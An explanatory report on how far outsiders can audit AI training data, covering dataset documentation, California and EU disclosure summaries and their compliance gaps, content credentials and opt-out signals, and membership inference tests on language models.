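Pushkarna and colleagues spent two years helping 12 teams write 22 Data Cards. They found that people often started from a finished card for a similar dataset instead of the blank template. This saved time, but people copied answers that were wrong for the new dataset, along with any mistakes in the first card. Some teams deleted questions they considered irrelevant, and others wrote "N/A" when they were unsure.

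An "N/A" beside the upstream sources could mean that there were none, that the team didn't know, or that the company preferred not to say. Research participants wanted cards to distinguish information a company was withholding from information nobody had. The distinction matters even more to an auditor, who could ask for withheld information but would have to reconstruct whatever nobody had.

In one case study, a team started its data card only after finishing the dataset, and had to collect the facts from several documents. The card was still useful because it showed that nearly 40% of the labels for people's apparent age were "unknown". This led reviewers to ask how the team had decided when to use that label.

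All of this evidence comes from teams at one company that had researchers helping them. Teams without that help may well do worse. In another part of the research, 30 of the company's experts could not name any examples of excellent documentation, though they quickly named poor ones.

Commercial AI developers tend to publish even less about their training data. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that, in the index's December 2025 edition, training data was among the subjects developers disclosed least about, especially how they acquired it.

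### California's high-level summary

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through the 12 topics a developer's summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough), whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether any of it is under copyright, and when the data was collected. The law sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

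OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It lists the sources as public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, but doesn't name any datasets or owners. OpenAI writes that it uses "data that may be protected by copyright and data in the public domain".

According to the summary, OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and "first used our datasets for systems development in 2021". OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so the 2021 date presumably excludes its older models, perhaps because the law does not cover them.

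Anthropic's document is longer. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, calls it possibly the best of its kind but argues that it falls short of the law. Anthropic gives the size of its data as "billions of tokens", although Meta had trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Anthropic refers readers to each model's documentation for the collection period, but Johnston found none in the one for Claude Opus 4.7, then the latest release. Anthropic also writes that its data "may include" consumer information to the extent that its sources contain it, which would be true of almost any dataset.

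xAI, which develops the Grok models, also published a summary. According to Popular AI, it too names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material.

Other companies may follow these examples. The law firm Goodwin (2026) wrote in January that many developers seemed to have been waiting for the largest ones to publish first, and it expected them to base their own summaries on those. If they do, vague answers could spread between companies much as mistakes spread between Data Cards.

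### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The summary must cover every stage of training, and the requirement applies to open models too.

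The template requires a provider to list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. A small company can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that crawled two million domains would have to name 200,000 of them.

Few providers have followed this rule. The table compares some of the template's fields with the answers in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

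| Subject | What the template requires | What OpenAI entered |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Name and link for each | Common Crawl |
| Crawled websites | Top 10% of domain names | Kinds of site, such as research repositories and "region-specific portals" |
| Period of crawling | First and last month | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
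| Data licensed from rights holders | Yes or no, and the type of content | "Other", with a note about partnerships |
| Models used to make synthetic data | Names of models on the market, and information about any others | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and third-party models |

OpenAI's description of the websites doesn't help our publisher, because "community and general-interest sites" might or might not include newspapers. The template has only yes and no boxes for licensing deals, but OpenAI added a third.

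Even a full list of domains would leave large gaps, because the list covers only websites that the provider crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. The provider reports public datasets such as Common Crawl in a different field, which gives their names but not the websites in them. If our publisher's article reached the model through Common Crawl, the publisher's domain would not have to appear anywhere in the summary.

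The template also lets developers leave a public dataset unnamed unless it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type they used. For a developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, would have about 26 billion tokens if the average book had 100,000 words. The developer could use all of Books3 and mention it only in a general description of other datasets.

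The Commission left these details out to protect trade secrets and because it interpreted the word "summary" to mean that providers need not identify individual works. It recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from a domain that is not on the list.

### Checks on compliance

The duty to publish training data summaries began in August 2025 for new models, and models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission could not enforce the duty for the first year. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they had found five summaries, none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Four passed their assessment, including those for Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed.

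Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that the large companies were stalling, each waiting for another to publish first. It adds that they may have been reluctant to admit that they all rely on much the same public data.

Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, and providers that break the rule risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Many summaries appeared around that date. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on the EU market on April 23, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29. The Commission's notice requires a summary by the day a model goes on the market, so this one was about three months late. The GPT-6 Astra summary came out a day before the model.

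The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin (AIAL), where Blankvoort and Pandit work, tracks the summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that, as of August 7, most providers that mentioned Common Crawl did not specify which crawls they had used, and no provider had named the websites it crawled. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

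AIAL had found 80 training data summaries and graded 64 of them by early December, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. The lab gives each summary one grade for transparency (how clear and complete it is) and another for usefulness (how far someone could use it to exercise their rights).

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
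| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |

Only 11 of the 64 summaries received a B+ or better for usefulness, and none of those came from the large companies in the table. Small developers of open models probably have an easier task, because a team that trains on public datasets can name them. They also have less reason to worry about competitors. But their summaries show that the template allows useful answers.

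Enforcement seems to have affected the number of summaries more than their content. In August, the lab had found only one from a Chinese company, MiniMax. By December, DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance had published theirs too, but none received more than a C for usefulness.

The lab also lists 46 models that it believes should have a summary but don't, including 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. It calls this analysis preliminary, and the true number may be lower because the Commission lets a provider use one summary for several models if the contents would be identical. For example, the lab could not tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed its own summary when GPT-5.6 Luna already had one.

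The lab can grade a summary on whether its answers are clear and complete, but not on whether they are true, because it has no access to the training data. Maynard points out in a comparison of several providers' summaries that nobody audits the answers. Maynard adds that a provider with one small licensed dataset ticks the same box as one that trained almost entirely on licensed data.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand information and corrections. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright compliance. According to AIAL, the office is also investigating the summaries. But it will not check whether a provider used a particular work, so our publisher could not rely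 on it to find out whether its article was used.

### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI sued to block AB 2013 around the time the law took effect. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, identifies two main claims. The first is that the law forces the company to give up trade secrets, which would violate the Fifth Amendment's protection of private property. The second is that it forces the company to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. xAI also argues that the law is too vague.

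On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continues. He considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Popular AI reports that the court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later. The court will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and the law remains in force in the meantime.

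In its appeal, xAI argued that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI had not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal.

Both arguments depend on how much detail the law demands. The summaries companies have published so far seem too general to teach a competitor much. If such summaries satisfy the law, xAI's secrets are probably safe, but rights holders get little from the law. If California can require the names of datasets and their owners, the summaries would be more useful and xAI's objection would be stronger.

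California's *Civil Code section 3111* leaves open how much the summary must cover. It requires a "high-level summary", but introduces the list of topics with "including, but not limited to". At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

### How much detail would help

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), which concerns copyrighted works in training data, would go much further. As introduced in February 2025, it would let copyright owners sue a developer that failed to give them a required list of materials or notice. They could claim $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater.

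*OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers in December 2025 not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. The representative cited the company's agreements with news organizations as evidence of cooperation.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to AB 412 on more practical grounds, arguing that lists of individual works would require information that often does not exist. FineWeb and similar open web corpora support this argument because they do not record each page's owner or licence. A developer with similar records could not list the copyrighted works and their owners just by searching its metadata.

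The objection is weaker when the owner supplies the text. Our publisher could send its article to the developer, which could search the training files for matching passages. The search would miss thorough rewrites, but the developer would not need to know in advance who owned anything. A rule limited to such searches would therefore avoid most of the problem.

Orr argues that more detailed lists of contents would still show what a developer used but not why. Those reasons determine whose work ends up in a dataset and who can object. For instance, outsiders do not know how the crawlers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI choose which pages to collect first. Orr also argues that documentation written afterwards tends to present improvised decisions as an orderly plan.

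This criticism applies more to the legal summaries than to the older formats. Datasheets include questions about how the creators chose their sample, and the most detailed questions on a Data Card are about the reasons for decisions. But teams find those questions hardest, and a company facing copyright lawsuits has another reason to avoid answering them. A log written as decisions are made, like the one Ojewale and colleagues propose, would be better evidence than an explanation written for publication.

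Our publisher can establish that its article was in the data without knowing why a developer chose a crawl, but it would need those reasons to find out whether someone noticed the copyright notice and decided to use the article anyway.

### What a reader can check

Readers without access to the training data can still check a developer's statements against each other. OpenAI's California summary says the company started collecting data in about 2018. Its summary for GPT-5.5 gives the same year for the start of crawling, but the one for GPT-6 Astra gives March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded. In the template, this field covers only crawling by the provider or on its behalf. OpenAI may have bought older material or included someone else's archive, but it does not explain the date in the summary.

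The wording of an answer can also make it less informative than it seems. OpenAI writes that "some data" for GPT-6 Astra dates from no later than August 6, 2026, which sets no limit on the rest. It also ticked "no" for training on users' interactions with the model but "yes" for interactions with its other products, giving ChatGPT as an example. Someone who uses the model through ChatGPT could easily misunderstand the "no".

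If a summary names a public dataset and its version, readers can check what the dataset contains. Our publisher could search Common Crawl's index for its articles if it knew which crawls the developer had used. A match would not prove that the training data included those articles. But the developer's admission that it used the dataset is fairly good evidence that it did, since a company being sued by publishers has little reason to admit this falsely.

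A denial or an omission is much weaker evidence. Johnston notes that Anthropic's California disclosure does not mention the pirated books revealed by litigation, or clearly cover the printed books the company bought and scanned. A reader who treated the disclosure as a complete list would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had no such books.

Even if the domain list is accurate and doesn't name our publisher, the article could still be in the training data, because the publisher's site might rank below the top 10% or the text might have come from another source. If the developer said it had excluded the article, the publisher would have only the developer's word for it. To check that claim, an auditor would have to search the final training files and obtain proof, possibly cryptographic, that those were the files used to train the model.

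## Content credentials and machine-readable rights signals

Rights holders can attach machine-readable statements to their own work without waiting for a developer to describe its training data. Some of these signals are part of a file and travel with it, while others apply to a web address. Suppose a freelance photographer took the picture that accompanies our publisher's article, kept the copyright and does not want anyone to train AI on it.

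### How a content credential works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI and several camera makers. Its standard calls a content credential a manifest. Version 2.3 of the specification, from C2PA (2026), describes how a camera or editing program makes one:

1. The program writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as the camera model or the edits someone made.
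2. It hashes the bytes of the file and saves the result as another assertion. This "hard binding" ties the manifest to one exact file.
3. It writes a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. A certificate identifies the holder of that key.
5. It embeds the manifest in the file.

The hash in step 2 must leave out the bytes the manifest will occupy, because the manifest contains the hash. In one of the specification's examples, the program skips 4,213 bytes, starting at byte 9,960.

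To check the credential, a program first verifies the signature. It then hashes each assertion again and compares the results with the hashes in the claim to detect altered assertions. Finally, it hashes the file and compares the result with the hard binding to detect changes to the picture.

The signer is responsible for only some of the assertions in a manifest. The claim lists these as "created" assertions, such as a camera model recorded by the camera. It lists assertions that come from elsewhere separately, as "gathered" assertions, and C2PA gives information entered by a person as an example. A copyright line typed in by the photographer would normally be a gathered assertion, so a valid signature from the camera would not confirm it.

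### Resized images and lost manifests

Websites often serve smaller or more compressed copies of their photographs. A resized photograph looks the same to a reader, but its bytes are different, so the hash no longer matches. Software that supports the standard can add a new manifest that records the resizing and refers to the original manifest. Other software may remove the original manifest or leave it in place even though it no longer matches the file.

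The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains the main metadata standard for news photographs, checks the images on news sites every month. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of 6,845 images had a manifest in July 2026. Thirteen were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its file. IPTC says such mismatches typically occur when a content delivery network, a service that stores and serves copies of a site's files, re-encodes the picture.

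The standard calls its method for finding a lost manifest a soft binding. One kind is a fingerprint, a set of values computed from the picture's appearance that stays similar after resizing. The other is an invisible watermark, a pattern hidden in the pixels that can hold a reference to the manifest. Either can lead to a copy of the manifest in an online repository, if someone has stored one there.

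A recovered manifest is weaker evidence than an intact one. Fingerprints are not unique, so a search could return the manifest of a similar picture, such as the next frame from the same camera. Even if the search returns the right manifest, its hash won't match the file, so an auditor can't rule out edits. C2PA therefore forbids using a soft binding as a hard binding.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, compares signed provenance, invisible watermarks and fingerprints. The report warns that no single technology can reliably distinguish AI-generated media from authentic media, according to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026). The Decoder adds that even combinations of these technologies have limits. This kind of detection is not enough for a rights audit, because a watermark could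 correctly identify a picture as a real photograph without showing who owns it.

### Permission to train

C2PA's standard included an assertion about AI training until version 2.0 removed it in January 2024, as part of a change that made hardware and software the signers instead of people and organizations. A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), now defines the assertion.

CAWG's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* lets a creator mark a use as "allowed", "notAllowed" or "constrained". The assertion is still stored in a C2PA manifest, but its labels begin with "cawg." instead of "c2pa." because CAWG can't use C2PA's prefix. A program that looks only for the old "c2pa." labels would miss a refusal under the new ones. The old labels, listed in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, covered data mining, AI training, generative AI training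 and inference (the use of a finished model) separately.

Hardly anyone uses the new assertion. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* reports that a search of images from 502 publishers found it at only one, IPTC itself.

Photographers can also use the Data Mining property, which IPTC developed with the PLUS Coalition, an image licensing group. It records the same kind of preference in XMP, a block of descriptive data inside the file. It doesn't require a signature, so it is easier to use, but anyone could change it unnoticed. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, points out that the preference stays with the image when an agency's customer publishes it.

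### What happens to credentials online

A crawler can use a content credential only if it is still in the file a website serves. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that it had a content credential. They posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential, and only YouTube disclosed in any way that the video was not real.

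The test used a single video, but the result was the same on every platform, including some whose owners help run C2PA. A credential can also disappear before upload. A reporter for The Decoder kept a Sora video's credential by using the download button, but lost it by right-clicking and choosing "Save as".

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran two larger tests on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It measured whether the platforms labelled AI-generated posts, not whether they kept the credentials. A platform can read a credential during upload, add a label and then delete the credential.

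| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, 2025 | One video on eight platforms | No platform kept the credential |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 posts labelled (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third |

Instagram did worst in the Indicator test of March 2026, labelling 15 of 105 images. IPTC traced some of the failures to incompatible formats. Google and OpenAI put the provenance information in a C2PA manifest, while Meta's image generator uses an ordinary IPTC field. LinkedIn read the manifests but not the IPTC field. Pinterest read the IPTC field and OpenAI's manifests, but not Google's, which followed a different version of the standard. LinkedIn and Pinterest therefore each recognised content from two of the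 three companies, which would explain why both scored 67%.

News sites also serve most of their pictures without metadata. In November 2026, IPTC's *Metawatch* analysed 7,350 images from 477 publishers. Only 9.9% had any IPTC data and 0.54%, or about 40 images, had a C2PA manifest. The crawler found no embedded metadata at 377 of the publishers.

IPTC's *About Metawatch* compares its results with a 2018 study by IMATAG. The share of images with a credit or copyright field was 8% in 2018 and 7.7% in September 2026, while the share with no metadata rose from 80% to 89.3%. For individual publishers, IPTC uses IMATAG's 2019 update as the baseline. The share of images with credit data rose from 0% to 95% at USA Today and fell from 31% to 0% at the Washington Post.

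The two studies chose images differently, with IPTC taking only the main photograph from each article. That photograph is more likely than others to have come from an agency with its credit intact, so this choice could exaggerate improvements, but it makes the declines more convincing. When the data is missing, IPTC usually cannot tell whether the publisher never embedded it or a delivery network removed it.

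### Metadata in image training sets

Many image training sets list the web addresses of images instead of including the images. CommonPool, for example, has 12.8 billion entries from Common Crawl, made up of image addresses, captions and some metadata. Each developer has to download the images, often with a program called img2dataset, which resizes them by default and saves their EXIF data in a separate record. EXIF is a standard set of fields that cameras write, including one for copyright.

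A separate EXIF record can preserve the photographer's copyright line after an image is resized. But it doesn't include the C2PA manifest or the Data Mining property, which are stored in other parts of the file. If the developer saves only the resized image and the EXIF record, any training opt-out stored in those other parts is lost before the model is trained.

*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) measured how often CommonPool's images have signs of copyright. The study examined 47.7 million English-captioned images that were still online.

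| Where they looked | Images with a copyright notice or entry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EXIF copyright field | 1.09 million | 2.28% |
| Caption | 98,555 | 0.21% |
| Text inside the picture | 38,697 | 0.08% |
| Any of these | 1.22 million | 2.55% |

The total is nearly the sum of the three rows, so a developer who checked only one place would miss some notices. If the rate is similar in the full collection, about 122 million of its English-captioned images have a notice. The EXIF count includes any entry in the copyright field, even if it doesn't name the true owner.

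Watermarks were more common. Lee and colleagues looked through 955 random CommonPool images by hand and found watermarks on 106 of them (11%). Programs were unreliable at detecting these watermarks, partly because they flagged other text as watermarks. The most precise of the four programs tested was correct in about half of its detections and missed about 40% of the watermarked images.

The study did not count IPTC data or C2PA manifests. Manifests are probably very rare in CommonPool, which came out in 2023, because C2PA published the first version of its standard in December 2021. IPTC's figure of 0.54% for recent news images gives a rough idea of how many a new crawl might find, but even those may not help photographers much. Of the 15 manifests that IPTC found in July, OpenAI had signed six, more than anyone else, and IPTC, Adobe and Canva had signed the rest. A developer could use OpenAI's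 signatures to avoid AI-generated pictures, but not to identify a photographer's work.

CommonPool also leaves out the address of the page where each picture appeared, and the picture often comes from a different domain than the page. Among images from the 50 largest domains, 27.1% came from content delivery networks and 18.6% from website hosting services. An auditor can't learn from the terms on amazonaws.com, for example, what the site that used the picture allowed. Lee and colleagues recommend that future datasets include the page address, as the large text corpora already do.

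C2PA's standard can also cover a whole folder of training data. One signed manifest lists a hash for each file, so an auditor can check whether any file has changed since it was signed. The dataset's creator would sign the manifest, so a photographer's rights would be no clearer than before.

### Credentials for plain text

Language models learn mostly from text, which is hard to attach a credential to. A photograph file can hold data that viewers never see, but a plain text file contains only characters. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard therefore encodes the credential in variation selectors, invisible characters that normally choose between different forms of the character before them. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 variation selectors, so each can represent one of the 256 possible byte values.

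*Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), a paper for Unicode's technical committee, objects that C2PA's use of variation selectors breaks Unicode's rules for them, although the characters themselves are valid. It suggests that C2PA may have acted because of Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires AI companies to mark generated text in a machine-readable way. The scheme may therefore have more to do with labelling AI output than with protecting writers.

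The manifest can also take up a lot of space. One as long as the 4,213-byte example would add 4,213 invisible characters to a 1,000-word article that has only about 6,000 visible ones. A developer has good reason to delete the invisible characters, which would otherwise become thousands of meaningless tokens.

The *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* adds the manifest at the end of the text. The manifest survives if someone copies the whole article, but not if they quote a paragraph from the middle. Because the hash covers the text, a pipeline that removed one repeated sentence would break the binding. Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard adds separate methods for structured text and HTML. Text extraction could remove the manifest from a web page along with the menus and scripts, and FineWeb, for example, has no field to save it in.

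### Signals tied to a web address

Publishers more often put their preferences on the website itself. The most common method is to block crawlers in robots.txt. In 2026, IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* counted how many of about 500 news publishers used each of several methods.

| Signal | Where it is | Publishers using it |
|---|---|---|
| Block on OpenAI's GPTBot crawler | robots.txt | 194 |
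| TDMRep, a protocol for reserving rights over data mining | Separate file on the site | 9 |
| ai.txt | Separate file on the site | 3 |
| Really Simple Licensing | Link in robots.txt to a file of licence terms | 2 |

Just over half of the publishers blocked none of the 63 crawlers on IPTC's list. More publishers blocked Common Crawl's crawler (41.3%) than any other. Publishers have to name each crawler they want to block, and 14% of those that blocked GPTBot had not blocked Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Some may have done this on purpose, for instance because they had a deal with one company, but others may have an outdated list.

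Blocking a crawler also doesn't distinguish between uses. A publisher might welcome a search engine but object to AI training, and the same crawler could collect pages for both. Newer proposals let a site state a preference for each use. Cloudflare, a large content delivery network, has a robots.txt format with separate yes-or-no answers for search, AI training and the use of pages as input to AI systems. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a common vocabulary for AI preferences that sites can use in robots.txt or send along with each page.

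In the EU, the choice of format may have legal consequences. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets rights holders opt out of data mining, but IPTC notes that the opt-out must be machine-readable. According to IPTC, the European Commission is preparing a list of generally agreed opt-out protocols.

All these site-level signals stop applying when someone copies the work elsewhere, as the aggregator did with our publisher's article. The photographer has even less control. In a paper for an IETF workshop, IPTC and PLUS point out that image creators often can't edit robots.txt because they don't run the sites that publish their work. The photographer can put a refusal in the image file, but a site may remove it when resizing the picture.

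Image datasets such as CommonPool create another gap, because the program that downloads a picture is not the crawler that found it. Lee and colleagues examined robots.txt files for sites that supplied 1.13 million of the images. About 538,000 of those images came from sites that blocked GPTBot completely, while only about 19,000 came from sites that completely blocked crawlers in general. CommonPool downloads don't use the name of any AI crawler by default, so the blocks on GPTBot don't apply to them. IPTC found that 12.6% of news publishers block img2dataset by name, but the block works only if the program identifies itself.

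Sites can also add opt-outs after their content has been collected. About 314,000 of the images were on sites that blocked Common Crawl. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the sites added the block after it had visited. CommonPool's list of addresses still points developers to those sites. The Apertus team avoided a similar problem with text by applying sites' newer rules to old crawls.

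### Credentials as evidence in an audit

A valid credential shows who signed a set of statements about a file. With a trusted time-stamp, it also shows that they signed by a certain date, even if the certificate has since expired. This could help the photographer prove that the refusal existed before a developer downloaded the picture. A robots.txt file has no built-in proof of its date, so an auditor would need an archived copy from the right day.

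A signature does not prove ownership. Someone could download the photograph, open it in an editing program that supports C2PA and export it with a new credential. The signature would be valid, but CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that it comes from the vendor of the software or hardware, not from the creator. An identity assertion can add a named person and their role. That person has to prove control of the identity, but could still falsely claim to have taken the picture. To find out who owned it, an auditor might need the original camera file or a contract.

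A missing credential is not evidence of an image's origin or of permission to use it. More than 99% of the images in IPTC's November survey had no manifest. The camera may not have supported the standard, or a website may have removed the data. If a developer treated every unmarked image as free to use, the selection would depend mostly on how websites process images.

A refusal in an image file doesn't show that the developer saw it. If an auditor finds the image's address in a training set and the original file still contains a "notAllowed" assertion, the developer could have read the assertion, but the pipeline's records would have to show whether the software looked for it. The software would need to read the metadata before resizing the image, then save what it found, whether it kept the image, the download date, and the image and page addresses. It should also record when it looked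 and found nothing, because otherwise an empty field could mean either that the image had no signal or that nobody checked.

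## Testing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training set

If a developer has no usable records or refuses to share them, a publisher can still test the finished model. A language model usually predicts text from its training set slightly better than similar text from outside it. Membership inference uses this difference to estimate whether a given text was in the training set. Researchers call texts in the training set "members" and all other texts "non-members".

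In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) developed an early version of this test for models that sort records into classes. They trained a second model to distinguish the first model's predictions on its training records from its predictions on other records. Security researchers call these tests attacks because the presence of someone's record in a dataset can itself be private information, as with the hospital discharge records in one of the paper's datasets.

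### From loss to a decision

A language model gives each token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token)

Here n is the number of tokens. A low loss means that the model predicted the text well.

The simplest test flags a text as a member if its loss is below some threshold. But a model may also predict a routine weather report well without having trained on it. A better test runs the same text through a reference model, ideally a similar one that did not train on the text, and subtracts:

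score = loss under the tested model − loss under the reference model

If our article has a loss of 2.40 under the tested model and 2.45 under the reference model, its score is −0.05. A lower score is stronger evidence of membership. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) also describes scores that need no reference model. One divides the loss by the text's compressed size, measured with the common compression program zlib. Another compares the loss with the losses on slightly altered versions of the text, and a third uses only the tokens that are least likely under the model.

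The true positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. To compare tests without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the probability that a random member gets a more member-like score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

### When few candidates are members

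Suppose our publisher tests 10,000 articles, of which 100 were in the training set, using a test with a true positive rate of 3.8% and a false positive rate of 1%. The test flags about four of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so about 96% of its flags are wrong. It still classifies about 98% of the articles correctly, because it clears the other 9,801 non-members, but a test that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly.

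These error rates come from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, who tested a model with one billion parameters from the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 family. With a refined score and a separate threshold for each type of text, they raised the true positive rate to 31.4%. If π is the share of candidates that are members, the share of flagged texts that are really members is:

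π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

| Share of candidates that are members | Correct flags, 3.8% true positive rate | Correct flags, 31.4% true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 97% |
| 10% | 30% | 78% |
| 1% | 4% | 24% |

Both columns are based on an assumed false positive rate of 1%. The publisher would not know which row applies, because it is trying to find out what share of its articles is in the training set.

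### Early tests that detected dates

Several early tests on language models had reported AUCs above 0.7. Many relied on benchmarks such as WikiMIA (2023), which used Wikipedia articles written before 2017 as members and articles written after the start of 2023 as non-members. The two groups also differ in content, because the later articles mention later events. *CheckMIABench* (2026) cites a classifier that only counted words, without using the language model, and identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a false positive rate of 5%. This was far better than the best membership test proposed with WikiMIA.

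Duan and colleagues showed how much the dates of the texts affect test results. They tested the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and drew members and non-members from the same sources. No test had an AUC above 0.6 except on computer code. On Wikipedia, the reference test had an AUC of 0.579 for the largest model. When they replaced the non-members with Wikipedia articles from August 2023 onwards, that AUC rose to 0.796.

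They also found that non-members often share wording with the training data. In the Wikipedia sample, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in an average non-member also appeared in the training set, compared with 13.9% for the later articles.

### Results with better controls

To check whether the weak results came from weak tests, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran one of the strongest known tests on a large scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of web text. About half of these models had trained on any given text, so the researchers could compare the tested model's loss on that text with the losses of models that had trained on it and models that had not.

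When the models were trained in a single pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest, with about a billion. Detection was easier with less training data. A model with 140 million parameters reached 0.753 after a single pass through about a seventh of the standard amount. Repetition also made detection easier. In one model trained on the same data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. Pages that a developer repeats on purpose, as the Olmo 3 team did with its best ones, should therefore be easier to detect.

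*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. It matched texts in the training set (members) with texts outside it (non-members) by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. A word-counting classifier could then do no better than guess, which suggests that the matching worked. The best average AUC was 0.68, achieved by two tests, including the simple zlib score. On data from the main phase of training, the zlib score's AUC averaged only 0.59. Deliberately mismatching the two groups shifted some AUCs by as much as 0.42.

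Banaei and colleagues measured the effect of a single document more directly. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair for training. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2's training in the original order, replacing a small part of the data with the chosen documents. They used the Allen Institute's own model, trained on the original data, as the reference.

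Training once on a document the model had not seen before raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. This effect is small compared with the other differences between models. Scientific papers that neither model had trained on were about 4% more likely per token in the new model, because it had trained on other papers from the same site. An auditor who only compared the two models could mistake this increase for evidence that the new model had trained on those papers.

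The reference test had an AUC of 0.767, even with a reference model far closer to the tested one than an outside auditor could normally obtain. Detection again improved with repetition, and the test caught most training-set papers at a 1% false positive rate once the number of exposures reached somewhere between four and eight.

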